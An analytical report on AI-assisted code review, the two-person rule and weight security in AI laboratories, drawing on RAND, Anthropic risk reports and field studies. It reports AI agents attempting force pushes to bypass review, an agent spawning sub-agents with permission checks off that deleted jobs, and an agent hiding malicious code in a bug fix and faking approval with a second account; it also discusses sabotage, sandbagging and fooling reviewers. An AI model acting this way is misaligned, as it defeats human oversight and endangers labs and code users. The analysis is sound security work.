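# AI-assisted code review and the two-person rule in secure research environments

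## The two-person rule for code and where approval time goes

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed edit to shared software before it takes effect. The software industry routinely uses it to catch faults and spread knowledge of the code. Organisations with sensitive systems, including AI laboratories, also use it as a security control. They apply a two-person rule, under which a sensitive action can proceed only after two authorised people, each able to spot an error or abuse, have agreed to it. The rule slows work because the author has to wait for a colleague. Since 2024 companies have been using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to shorten the wait. Some of these tools comment on an edit for the human reviewer, while others determine whether a human needs to review it at all. Most public evidence about them comes from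 product and infrastructure code. Little of it concerns code that handles model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and results from ordinary code may not hold there.

### How a change reaches running code

A proposed edit to shared code is called a change, though GitHub, the code-hosting site, calls it a pull request and Meta calls it a diff. The author writes it in a private copy of the code, where it affects nobody else. *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast* describes the steps that follow for one engineer. The engineer compares the new version with the old in Google's internal review tool and runs a static analysis program, which looks for faults without executing the code. The change then goes to a second reviewer, a colleague who must approve it. The reviewer leaves comments, and the author answers each one by editing the code or replying. Every edit produces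 a new version for the reviewer to read. The exchange ends when the reviewer approves the change.

Merging comes next. It adds the change to the shared code, and so to every system the company builds from that code. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* describes a merge button that stays inactive until another developer has approved the change. AI laboratories have a similar requirement for their research systems. According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), merging code to the deployment branch, the version that goes into live use, requires approval from more than one party.

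A scientist can write a research script and run it directly on a cluster without merging it. A two-person rule that covers only merges misses this code, so a strict laboratory also has to require a second person's approval before code runs.

### Why laboratories block unreviewed code from model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights has a copy of the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, explains how code can expose the weights even when it contains no instruction to copy them. A function that returns the weight at a given position looks harmless, but an engineer can call it repeatedly to extract the whole model. A competent engineer can also extract the weights through code that runs the model with a loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors in training) chosen by the user. A reviewer in a hurry could approve either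 piece of code.

Level 3 of RAND's five security levels, which aims to stop criminal groups and insiders, requires at least two people to approve every update to sensitive code. The approval must be impossible to bypass, whether through a "force submit" feature, direct access to the files or a known flaw. Sensitive code includes code that can access the weights and any code or configuration file that affects the system's security.

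Researchers want to move faster than strict review allows. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that research can require "rapid iteration" on its infrastructure, and that exceptions with compensating controls are sometimes vital. The pace has risen since. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. If a researcher wants to run a new version every hour and review takes four hours, four versions will be waiting at any moment, and the researcher will have written the later ones without seeing the results of the earlier ones.

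After AI agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI isolated its workloads more strictly, which it said came with "great cost and delays to frontier research" (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Those measures were mostly barriers around running code, so the statement is not an estimate of the cost or delay from code review itself.

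One way to ease the conflict is to divide the environment by what the code can reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, proposes "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines with direct access to the weights. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run inside them, and nobody may program there interactively. Elsewhere on the laboratory's closed network, code without full human review may run in confined environments with few privileges. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to be used mainly for AI models writing and running their own experiments.

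The division helps researchers who can work without direct access to the weights. It helps much less with training, fine-tuning or studying a model's internals, all of which Thiergart and colleagues place inside the enclave. The document is version 0.1 and describes what laboratories should build, so it isn't evidence that any laboratory works this way.

### What the second person has to be able to do

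The US government's definition of *two-person control* requires more than two approvals. The glossary published by NIST, the federal standards agency, takes its wording from the national-security glossary CNSSI 4009. It calls for at least two authorised individuals, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task at hand and each familiar with the security requirements. The entry concerns the continuous surveillance of material, so it applies to code review by analogy. The capability test carries over well, because a colleague who approves code they cannot follow has not provided a second check.

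A good programmer can find an incorrect act, such as a calculation that overflows, from the code alone. But the code for an unauthorized act may be flawless, so to recognize it the reviewer must know what the author is supposed to be working on and which data the task requires.

The second person guards against honest mistakes, malicious insiders and stolen accounts. Honest mistakes are the everyday problem, and RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people with no ill intent. A malicious insider may have a grievance or may be acting under bribery or extortion, and may not know whom they are serving. RAND points out that a hostile state can pose as somebody else and fit its story to the employee's convictions. When an account is stolen, the apparent author may have done nothing at all. In the breach of the password company LastPass, which RAND cites, the attacker put a keystroke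 recorder on an employee's computer and used the captured password to reach sensitive material. A reviewer who only reads the code may miss that kind of attack, but asking the supposed author about an odd change, in person or by telephone, can expose it.

How well the second check works against each of these depends on its independence, meaning how well it can catch what the first check missed. People use "independence" to refer to at least three properties.

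Separate identity means that the two approvals come from two people with separate accounts. It blocks an insider acting alone or a thief with one password, provided the other person reviews the code. Software can enforce this property completely, which is probably why organisations verify it most often.

Separate judgement means the reviewer has formed their own view of the change by reading it. This matters most for catching honest mistakes, because the author has already looked at the code and believes it is right. A reviewer who accepts the author's description and skims the rest adds a second person's approval but very little judgement. Anchoring also weakens separate judgement, because a reviewer who starts from a list of earlier findings tends to focus on the code those findings cover and search less elsewhere.

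Separate control means that no single compromise or pressure can determine what both parties do. Two honest colleagues with good judgement lack it if one attacker holds both their laptops. At level 4, RAND addresses this by requiring at least 24 hours between the proposal of a change to the weight interface and its submission, so that an intruder with several employees' devices cannot propose and approve it overnight. To guard against collusion, NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff, in the control on dual authorisation that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce.

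A model acting as reviewer can have a separate identity from the author without having independent judgement or separate control. Its identity is separate because it runs under its own account. If the same model also wrote the code, it may miss the same flaws in review that it missed when writing. And if the author can edit the model's instructions, or plant text in the change that sways it, the review is no longer outside the author's control. Thiergart and colleagues list malicious code patterns that target model-based review among the threats a laboratory must screen for.

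### The places a model can take in the process

In the least intrusive arrangement, the code's author runs the model before submission, fixes the problems it finds and sends the colleague a cleaner change. In interviews conducted by GitHub, which sells Copilot, developers who used the tool this way reported about a third less back-and forth in review. That figure reflects their impressions rather than measured times. The second reviewer still reads everything, so the review loses independence only if the reviewer reads less carefully because of the earlier check.

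A model can also help the reviewer through comment-only review, in which it summarises the change or marks suspicious lines but a person still approves it. Developers seem to want no more than this. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) draws on survey research in which developers asked for help catching security problems, flagging high-risk changes and tracing a change's effects through the codebase, but rejected tools that merge changes by themselves. Comment-only review fully preserves separate identity, but it may weaken separate judgement because the model's comments can influence how the reviewer reads the code.

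Under risk-based approval, the estimated risk of a change determines how many people must approve it, and a model may supply all or part of the estimate. Giving a dangerous change a low score is then the serious error, because the person who might have caught the danger never sees the change. Risk-based approval also gives attackers a new goal, to make their changes look routine.

Automatic approval is at the far end. Software, usually including a model, approves a change without a second person, so only the author is involved if a human wrote the change, and there may be no one if a coding agent wrote it. GitHub does not go this far and insists that a developer owns the merge.

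Companies can combine these roles, for instance by sorting changes and automatically approving only the low-risk ones. Review also has benefits that a count of caught faults doesn't measure. Houck lists shared knowledge, collective ownership and the training of junior engineers, and a team loses some of each when it hands review to software.

### The parts of approval latency

Approval latency is the time from submitting a change to receiving the approval that lets it merge or run. It consists of the time the change waits in a queue for a person to open it, the time that person spends reading it, and any repeat rounds, each of which adds another wait and another reading.

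Published review times often measure something other than the wait for approval. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026) counts latency from submission to closure, which includes any delay after approval. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) cites earlier work in which accepted changes spent 29% to 63% of their review lifetime waiting to merge. No reviewer, human or model, can shorten that wait. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) proposes reducing it with software that merges a change as soon as a reviewer accepts it.

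Waits for code review vary widely between organisations. *Modern Code Review*, a 2018 case study, drew on the logs of 9 million reviewed changes at Google. According to the study's timings, as quoted in Graphite's *How Google does code review*, the median wait for first feedback was under an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones, and the median for the whole process was under four hours across changes of all sizes. In the survey behind *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), many research programmers waited four to seven days for a first response, although 84% of respondents spent no more than five hours a week on reviewing. The survey covered scientific programmers in general, and an AI laboratory may staff its reviews better.

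AI reviewers respond quickly by comparison. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found median waits of one to five minutes from the opening of a pull request to its first AI review. Copilot was slower, with a median of 17.7 minutes, and a quarter of its first reviews took 74 minutes or more.

In a hypothetical example, a change needs two rounds of human review and waits three hours before each. The reviewer reads for 15 minutes in the first round and 10 in the second. The example leaves out the time the author spends on fixes. A model check takes 20 minutes, which is the average review time Anthropic gives for its own tool.

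| Arrangement | Queueing | Human reading | Model check | Approval latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human rounds | 6 h | 25 min | none | 6 h 25 min |
| Two human rounds, reading time halved | 6 h | 12.5 min | none | about 6 h 13 min |
| Model check first, one human round | 3 h | 15 min | 20 min | 3 h 35 min |
| Automatic approval after the model check | none | none | 20 min | 20 min |

Halving the reading time saves about 12 minutes out of more than six hours. A summary that makes the reviewer twice as fast may save the reviewer useful time, but the author will hardly notice unless it also shortens the queue. Removing a round of review saves 2 hours 50 minutes, nearly all of it waiting.

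The time saved depends on how often the check removes a review round. Let *p* be the probability that it does, *q* the queue time and *r* the reading time for that round, and *m* the length of the check. The expected saving per change is *p*(*q* + *r*) − *m*. With the figures above, *q* + *r* is 190 minutes and *m* is 20, so the check saves time on average if it removes a round in just over one case in ten. In a team whose queues last only half an hour, *q* + *r* falls to 40 minutes, and the check must remove a round half the time to break even. If *p* were one third, on a generous reading of GitHub's figure, the team with the longer queue would save about 43 minutes per change and the other would lose about 7. Running the check while the change is already in the reviewer's queue avoids most of the added delay, as long as the author can make repairs before the reviewer starts.

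In the third row of the table, the second person accounts for 3 hours 15 minutes of the remaining 3 hours 35 minutes. Automatic approval removes that time, but it also removes the human check that the two-person rule requires. For changes to the interface around model weights, RAND's level 4 would cancel the reduction, because its 24-hour minimum is longer than every total in the table.

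## Human code review in Anthropic's case for protecting its models

RAND's levels are recommendations for laboratories, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published accounts of what it requires in practice. In May 2025 it reported on activating AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the tier of protection it uses for its more dangerous models. A section of that report headed "Change management for secure development" covers the practices for editing shared code. Change management is the usual name for an organisation's rules on who may propose, review and release an edit to its systems. Anthropic stated twice in early 2026 that it follows the practices in that section.

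The February 2026 statement is in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. The report assesses the risk that the model, working inside the company, would tamper with code, research or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible", and human code review is one of the safeguards behind that rating. The assessment leaves out harm that people cause on purpose, so the reviewer's task is to catch sabotage by an AI model. An appendix on protecting model weights covers theft by humans, which Anthropic guards against with a different kind of approval.

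### What people and Claude check before a merge

Anthropic requires human review before code enters a shared codebase. This review covers the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code.

A Claude model also checks proposed changes for common mistakes and obvious security holes, and compares what each change does with its description. That comparison could help against unauthorized acts, which a reviewer can't recognise from flawless code alone. But the engineer who proposes a change also writes its description. If an engineer adds a function that returns a chosen weight and truthfully describes it as a debugging aid, there is no mismatch to find. Somebody who knows the project has to ask why the debugging needs the weights.

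Claude's review is comment-only. A person can approve a change despite Claude's objections, and Claude can't approve one in the person's place. The review therefore need not delay approval, and it speeds approval up only when it saves a round of human review. Anthropic's description includes no review times or counts of the faults each reviewer catches.

Where appropriate, Anthropic also runs automatic tests of security invariants, which are rules that no change may break. For example, if two machines must never send each other network traffic, a test checks whether they can. A misleading code comment may sway a model or a tired colleague, but it doesn't affect these tests. However, the tests cover only the rules that someone thought to write down.

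Claude also writes code at Anthropic, so a Claude reviewer may be checking another Claude model's work. In February, the reviewer was Opus 4.5, while employees mainly used Opus 4.6. By April, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 had become the reviewer and employees were making heavy use of the more capable Mythos Preview. In both months, the reviewer was a generation older than the strongest model writing code. This gives some separation between them, but perhaps not much, since Anthropic describes Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as similar in training.

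Anthropic also avoided directly training Opus 4.6 to pass its code review. Such training could teach a model what the reviewer overlooks. The company did train Opus 4.6 partly on scores from other model judges, which used different prompts.

### Who counts as the reviewer

Requiring human review is weaker than requiring a second person. If an engineer asks Claude for a change, reads the result and merges it, a human has reviewed the code but no second person has seen it. In its 2026 descriptions, Anthropic doesn't specify whether the engineer who directed Claude may act as the reviewer, or how many people must approve a change.

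In 2024, RAND and OpenAI were more exact about numbers. RAND asked for at least two people, and OpenAI asked for more than one party. When these documents were written, it was safer to assume that the author of a change was a person. If an agent wrote the code, "more than one party" could mean two employees, or one employee and the agent.

RAND also insisted that nobody should be able to bypass the approval, which now matters for coding agents too. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 very rarely tried to force-push changes to the main branch of a repository. A force push replaces the shared version of the code with the sender's own. If the repository's settings allow it, the new code skips review. Blocking force pushes prevents this even when an agent ignores the review rule. Anthropic mentions the attempts as an example of somewhat security-sensitive behaviour and doesn't report that any of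 them bypassed a review.

### Code that runs before a colleague reads it

Human review is thinnest in early-stage research. Anthropic acknowledges that research code is "less consistently merged" into its primary codebase, and that security-relevant code is reviewed much more consistently than code for early-stage research. OpenAI similarly accepted exceptions in 2024 to allow rapid iteration.

Whether the gap matters depends on the harm. Anthropic tries not to rely too heavily on any single experiment, and it investigates a finding in more ways as more depends on it. Those habits can correct a faulty research script after it has run, but they don't help against a script that copies model weights, because that script has to succeed only once.

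When a coding agent writes the script, the human check before the script runs may be a permission prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually asks its user before running a command that isn't on the user's list of allowed types. The user set the task, so their answer doesn't count as a second person's approval under the two-person rule. For code that never merges, that answer may still be the only human decision before the code runs.

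Anthropic admits that this check is weak. Even a simple attempt to make a command look relevant to the user's request appears to fool the person approving it. The company thinks this is probably because the vast majority of these reviews turn up nothing malicious, so users become less cautious. Most users also let Claude Code change files and run simple commands, such as tests, without asking. Some code editors automatically execute certain files, so an agent that can edit those files can indirectly run code without approval. However, employees do often skim or read what the agent produces.

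If one command in 100,000 were malicious and an engineer approved 100 a day, the engineer would see a malicious one about once every 1,000 working days, or roughly every four years. That is little practice at spotting them. Reviewers of ordinary changes find honest mistakes often enough to have a reason to keep reading, but looking for mistakes doesn't train them much to suspect the author.

By April, Anthropic was putting its most autonomous agents either in sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach, or behind classifiers that can block an action. These measures automated part of the decision at the prompt, but Anthropic had not evaluated either one against the sabotage scenarios in its own report.

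*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists from ai.rud.is, describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody had approved the deletion, and no rule about merging code would have applied to it. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. Controls now in place would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

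### Approving access to the weights

Anthropic describes an explicit two-person control for access to model weights and other sensitive resources. A second employee must approve each request, which makes it harder for an attacker to get in by compromising a single person or account.

The employee who approves a request for access to a model's weights decides whether a colleague may reach them, but doesn't necessarily see the code that the colleague will run there. A code reviewer decides whether code may join the shared codebase, but may not know who will later run it or with what privileges. Using only one of these controls leaves a gap. If a laboratory only approves access, an engineer who has no access to the weights could add code to a service that does, and so expose them. An engineer who already has access could get around code review by running a private script that nobody else has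 read.

| Approval at Anthropic | Who gives it | What it permits | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge of a change | A human reviewer | Code enters a shared codebase | Research scripts that run without a merge |
| Access request | A second employee | A person reaches the weights or another sensitive resource | What the person does after gaining access |
| Agent's command | Usually the agent's own user | A command runs | Commands and edits that the user approves automatically |

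Anthropic treats an agent roughly as it treats one employee. In February it did not expect to give Opus 4.6 higher security permissions than a single insider has without adding further safeguards. In April it said that Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, so the model was not supposed to be able to grant itself access. It also said that the model occasionally received relatively sensitive internal access, which raised the risk of exposing data.

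In February and again in April, Anthropic redacted a note from the public description of the access rule, so outsiders can't tell whether the note contains an exception, a technical detail or something else.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections aim to stop most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. Anthropic acknowledges the larger limit, which is that they don't cover sophisticated insiders, and says they don't cover states with advanced methods of attack either. It defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or "can request time-limited access" to them.

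By that definition, many of the people who write and review code for handling weights would count as sophisticated insiders. The exclusion means only that Anthropic doesn't claim its protections as a whole would stop them, so a second approval could still help. Anthropic wrote that stopping them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

RAND's 2024 report set a stricter standard than Anthropic's. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders, while Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3 does not cover insiders with access to the weights. Anthropic has since recommended stronger protections for the industry than it says it has achieved. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's revised safety policy recommends that developers protect against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's level 4, which includes a 24-hour hold on changes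 to the weight interface.

### How much the safety case depends on review

Anthropic wrote in February that its confidence comes from the combination of its safeguards, including human review, and that no single safeguard gives very strong assurance on its own. The company graded the safeguards as weak, moderate or strong for each way a model might do damage.

Review matters most when a model plants a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a later model could use to break into the company's systems. Anthropic rated monitoring and related safeguards as moderate protection against this, and said the more consistent review of security-relevant code added assurance. It also anticipated that a model might mislead engineers by offering an innocent explanation for suspicious code.

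Anthropic's argument can work even if reviewers miss some backdoors. The company expects that a harmful model would probably have to make many attempts, and that a few clear detections would lead staff to search for the rest and restrict or withdraw the model. If a reviewer catches each attempt with probability *c*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*. A reviewer who catches 20% of attempts would have about an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten.

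That reasoning doesn't apply to a human thief, who may need only one change. The same reviewer would then have a 20% chance of catching it, and finding the code afterwards would not bring the weights back. The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. A disguise that fools a reviewer once will probably fool the same reviewer again, so ten attempts may give the reviewer little more chance of catching the code than one would.

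Review helps less when a model deliberately does slightly poor research. Slow code, dull ideas and small bugs look like ordinary failings, so a colleague who notices them has no reason to suspect sabotage. Anthropic's defence is that people stay closely involved in the work. In February it estimated that a model selectively underperforming probably wouldn't more than quadruple the time needed to implement a specific experiment or safeguard. Anthropic rated its limited dependence on AI as a weak protection.

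By April Anthropic had redefined that protection as limited trust in the model's reliability and raised the grade to moderate. Staff knew that Mythos Preview wrote vulnerable code and overstated research results, so they had good reason to check its work, even though they often gave it tasks lasting hours or a day. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable. People may read less carefully once they stop finding mistakes, and a model that rarely makes accidental mistakes could still do harm on purpose. In February the company had said its assessment would be undermined if models did important work that no human expert routinely reviewed in enough depth to spot serious problems.

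METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version of the February report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most with Anthropic about the tests of the model's intentions, which might mislead if the model recognised that it was being tested. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

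METR's criticism affects how much code review has to accomplish, although its executive summary doesn't discuss review. Anthropic argues that the model is unlikely to attempt sabotage and that the company's safeguards would probably catch an attempt. If the evidence about the model's intentions is weaker than Anthropic thought, the argument depends more on the safeguards, which include human review.

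METR was harsher about a related claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment also from February, rated the risk from AI that automates research and development as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was assessing the risk from automation rather than the quality of code review, but as a laboratory automates more research, its reviewers face more code that no colleague wrote.

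### From February to August 2026

In its April update, Anthropic kept February's wording on who reviews code and which codebases the requirement covers, and changed only the model that assists the human reviewers. The rule on access to weights and the exclusion of sophisticated insiders also stayed the same.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. A commentary on ai.rud.is lists ten controls on model weights from the report, including two-party approval of access. The ten match those in the earlier documents. Sophisticated insiders remained out of scope, and Anthropic stated that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet defend against them and the most capable states. The commentary doesn't cover human code review, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic kept, changed or dropped the February statement. This matters because by October the company's Claude Code team had a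 process that set approval by risk.

There was also no outside review of the August report when it came out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request one but had not done so.

In August Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. One of these incidents was an attack on code review during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute ran a challenge 122 times in late July with several models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, ai.rud.is reports, the agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, opened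 a pull request, and used a second account it controlled to fake approval.

Under a rule that counted only accounts, that change would have had two parties, although a single agent controlled both accounts. Inventing a second identity is easier on a public site, where strangers can register, than in a company that issues the accounts. Anthropic requires hardware security keys and approved devices for its sensitive systems, which should make it much harder, though an agent that could act through two employees' authenticated sessions would not need an invented identity.

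## Field studies of models that only comment on changes

Anthropic's account of its Claude reviewer does not establish whether a model's comments shorten the wait for approval. Researchers have looked for this effect at a home appliance maker, at Meta and in thousands of open-source projects, though not in code that handles model weights. One study reports merge times more than 60% shorter, but its comparison is the most vulnerable to selection bias. The other results range from a small speedup to a clear slowdown.

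### Slower closing times at Beko

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) examines the software division of Beko, a multinational appliance company. Beko had adopted a review bot that combined the open-source tool Qodo PR-Agent with one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The bot commented on every new change, and developers could still review each other's changes as before. The study covers 4,335 changes in three projects, 1,568 of them made after the bot was introduced.

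Developers marked 73.8% of the bot's comments as "resolved", the label meant for suggestions they had carried out. The true share may be lower. Cihan and colleagues counted only 157 commits (saved sets of edits) that followed a comment from the bot or a coworker, compared with more than 1,000 bot comments marked as resolved. One commit can settle several comments, but the researchers accept that some developers may have chosen the label for suggestions they ignored.

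The mean time to close a change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, though it fell in at least one of the three projects. These times include any delay after approval.

| Beko project | Closing time before | Closing time after | Human comments per change before | Human comments per change after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Online sales portal | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
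| 2. Management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 3. AI solutions hub | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |

In the one project that became faster, human comments fell by more than three quarters. Perhaps the bot dealt with faults that colleagues used to raise, or perhaps colleagues read less carefully. One developer warned that reviewers might assume the bot would already have flagged any other problem. The study counted comments but did not observe how people read, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference is crucial under a two-person rule, because less careful reading would mean that the project saved time by weakening the second person's check.

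The overall rise is weak evidence that the bot itself caused delay. The study had no comparison group of projects without the bot, and much of its data came from the summer, when many Beko developers are on holiday. During the study, Beko also began requiring authors to label every comment before closing a change. And because closing a change took seven times as long in project 3 as in project 1 even before the bot, a shift in the mix of projects could have moved the overall mean. Still, any time the bot saved was too small to show up in the overall mean. Yet ten of the 22 developers who answered a survey thought the bot had sped up development, while three thought it had slowed it down.

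### Meta's trials of suggested fixes

Meta ran randomised trials, which avoid most of these problems. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that drafts code to satisfy a human reviewer's comment. The tool doesn't look for faults itself. The author can apply the draft or ignore it, and a person still approves the change.

The first trial, in October and November 2024, compared reviews that included drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4o with reviews that had none. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review when drafts were shown, and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at them. The total time from publication to closing rose by 3.0%, which could be due to chance. The median review at Meta takes about 2.5 hours, so a 5.5% increase would add roughly eight minutes.

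Engineers told Meta that they felt obliged to check the drafted code before approving a change, so a reviewer who asked for a repair had more code to read. Meta withdrew the feature and redesigned it to show the draft in full to the author but collapsed to the reviewer, who could choose to open it. In a second trial, in November and December, none of the three times differed significantly from the control group's. Authors applied about a fifth of the drafts in both trials, so collapsing them for reviewers did not make them less useful to authors. Reviewers no longer had to read the drafts that authors didn't apply, and could still read the applied ones as part of the change.

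The redesign removed the slowdown but did not measurably save time. All three estimates in the second trial were slight increases, the largest 1.24%. The trials were meant to catch harm before a wider release, and so few drafts were in use that a large effect on the average review was unlikely. Meta later trained its own model on 64,000 past comments and repairs, and authors applied 28.7% of that model's drafts. But Meta gave the model to all its engineers at once, so there was no control group for measuring whether their reviews became faster.

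### Shorter merge times for changes that mention GPT

*The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* reports a much better result from GitHub. Changes made or reviewed with help from GPT took a median of 9 hours to merge, against 23 hours for a comparison group. In May 2024, the researchers collected 25,473 GitHub changes that mentioned "GPT". They used text-matching rules and manual checks to identify those in which somebody had used GPT for help. They compared 1,367 merged changes of this kind with similar ones that mentioned GPT for another reason, for example because the software called an OpenAI model.

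This category is broader than comment-only review because it includes both reviewers who asked GPT about a change and authors who used GPT to write one. In one example, the author credited GPT-4 with 99% of the code. A shorter merge time in this sample could therefore come from faster writing or repair of code, even if review did not improve.

Selection could also produce much of the difference. The study's regression controls for the size of the change, the number of commits and files, and the age of the project. Its coefficient for GPT assistance is −0.49 on the logarithm of merge time, which implies that assisted changes took about 39% less time to merge (*e*^−0.49 ≈ 0.61), well short of the headline figure of 60%.

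The remaining difference may reflect how actively people were working on each change. The biggest gap was in the phase the study calls "waiting for changes", which had a median of 3 hours with GPT and 24 hours without. That phase depends heavily on how quickly authors and reviewers answer each other. Someone who pastes a ChatGPT answer into a discussion is evidently working on the change, whereas the comparison group may include many changes that nobody touched for a day.

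A hypothetical case shows how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose people were actively working on 80% of the assisted changes but only 40% of the others, and that active work made a change merge 3.4 times as fast. The assisted group would then be about 39% faster even if GPT contributed nothing. Differences that large are not unusual, as the sevenfold gap between two Beko projects shows. One bias probably works in the other direction, because a change that stays open longer collects more comments, any of which might mention GPT. The study acknowledges that unmeasured factors may have affected its results. It neither establishes nor rules out that GPT saved review time.

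Two smaller studies recorded developers' opinions instead of waiting times. Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, asked nine developers to use a review tool in their daily work for fifteen days. Four said it saved them time, and two had used it only once. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to start from an AI review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Neither result is strong evidence about waiting times, because opinions and timings disagreed at Beko.

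### GitHub's own reviewer in open-source projects

In a larger study, *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) examined Copilot's code reviewer, a comment-only tool that GitHub released as a public preview in February 2025. They tracked 3,937 open-source projects written mostly in Python until February 2026. Their sample included 689 maintainers (the people who decide what a project merges) who had used the tool and 1,902 who had not.

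Changes from human accounts merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them. At any given moment, an open change with a Copilot review was 4.2% more likely to merge than one in the same project without a Copilot review. Changes from bot accounts, mostly simple programs that submit routine updates, were 21.5% less likely to merge at any given moment if Copilot had reviewed them. If those rates stayed constant while a change was open, an average wait of ten hours would fall to about 9 hours 36 minutes for a human's change and rise to about 12 hours 44 minutes for a bot's.

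The gain for human authors doesn't seem to come from Copilot reviewing smaller changes. When Xu and colleagues allowed for size, the gain for an average-sized change rose to 15.7%, though it was smaller for larger changes. A more serious doubt is that people may use Copilot on changes they already mean to merge soon, since it reviews a change only if the project has set it up or somebody asks for it.

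Adopting the tool did not reduce maintainers' work. They handled about 10% more changes, with 14% more comments on each, or roughly a quarter more comments in total. Submissions from people jumped in the first month and later fell below those of the comparison group, while submissions from bots kept rising. Quick feedback may encourage people to submit more changes for the same maintainers to review, so a tool can lengthen everyone's wait even if it shortens the review of a single change.

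### Review queues when AI writes most of the code

Growing queues also make it harder to judge the tools. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code. Its interviews suggested that teams may adopt AI reviewers because they are already struggling. Such a team could look slower after adoption even if the tool helped.

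He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company through such a period. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

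| Share of changes at the company | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The AI reviewers did not noticeably speed up human review. After adjusting for size, changes the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, though they did not need more rounds of review.

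In 2025 the slowest tenth of the company's merged changes came to take at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, a threshold that later fell. For changes with comments from a human reviewer, the threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, above its earlier level of 63. He and colleagues conclude that the company coped by sending work around human review. Late in the period it also began approving some changes automatically, so the recovery isn't evidence for comment-only review. Nearly a third of its changes now had no human reviewer, which a strict two-person rule would forbid.

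Revert rates stayed steady throughout, and authors did not submit an unusual number of bug fixes after their AI-written changes. These results are somewhat reassuring about faults that quickly break a product. They are weak evidence of security, because engineers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and code that exposed model weights might never cause a visible one. The review figures also come from a single company, with no comparison group. The researchers designed their main analysis to measure how AI coding tools affect output and did not isolate the effect of the AI reviewers.

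Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use records from the engineering analytics company Jellyfish to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. In their August version, which covered 718 firms, they found that review times rose after firms adopted coding agents. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the November version, which covers 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers. In that version, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer.

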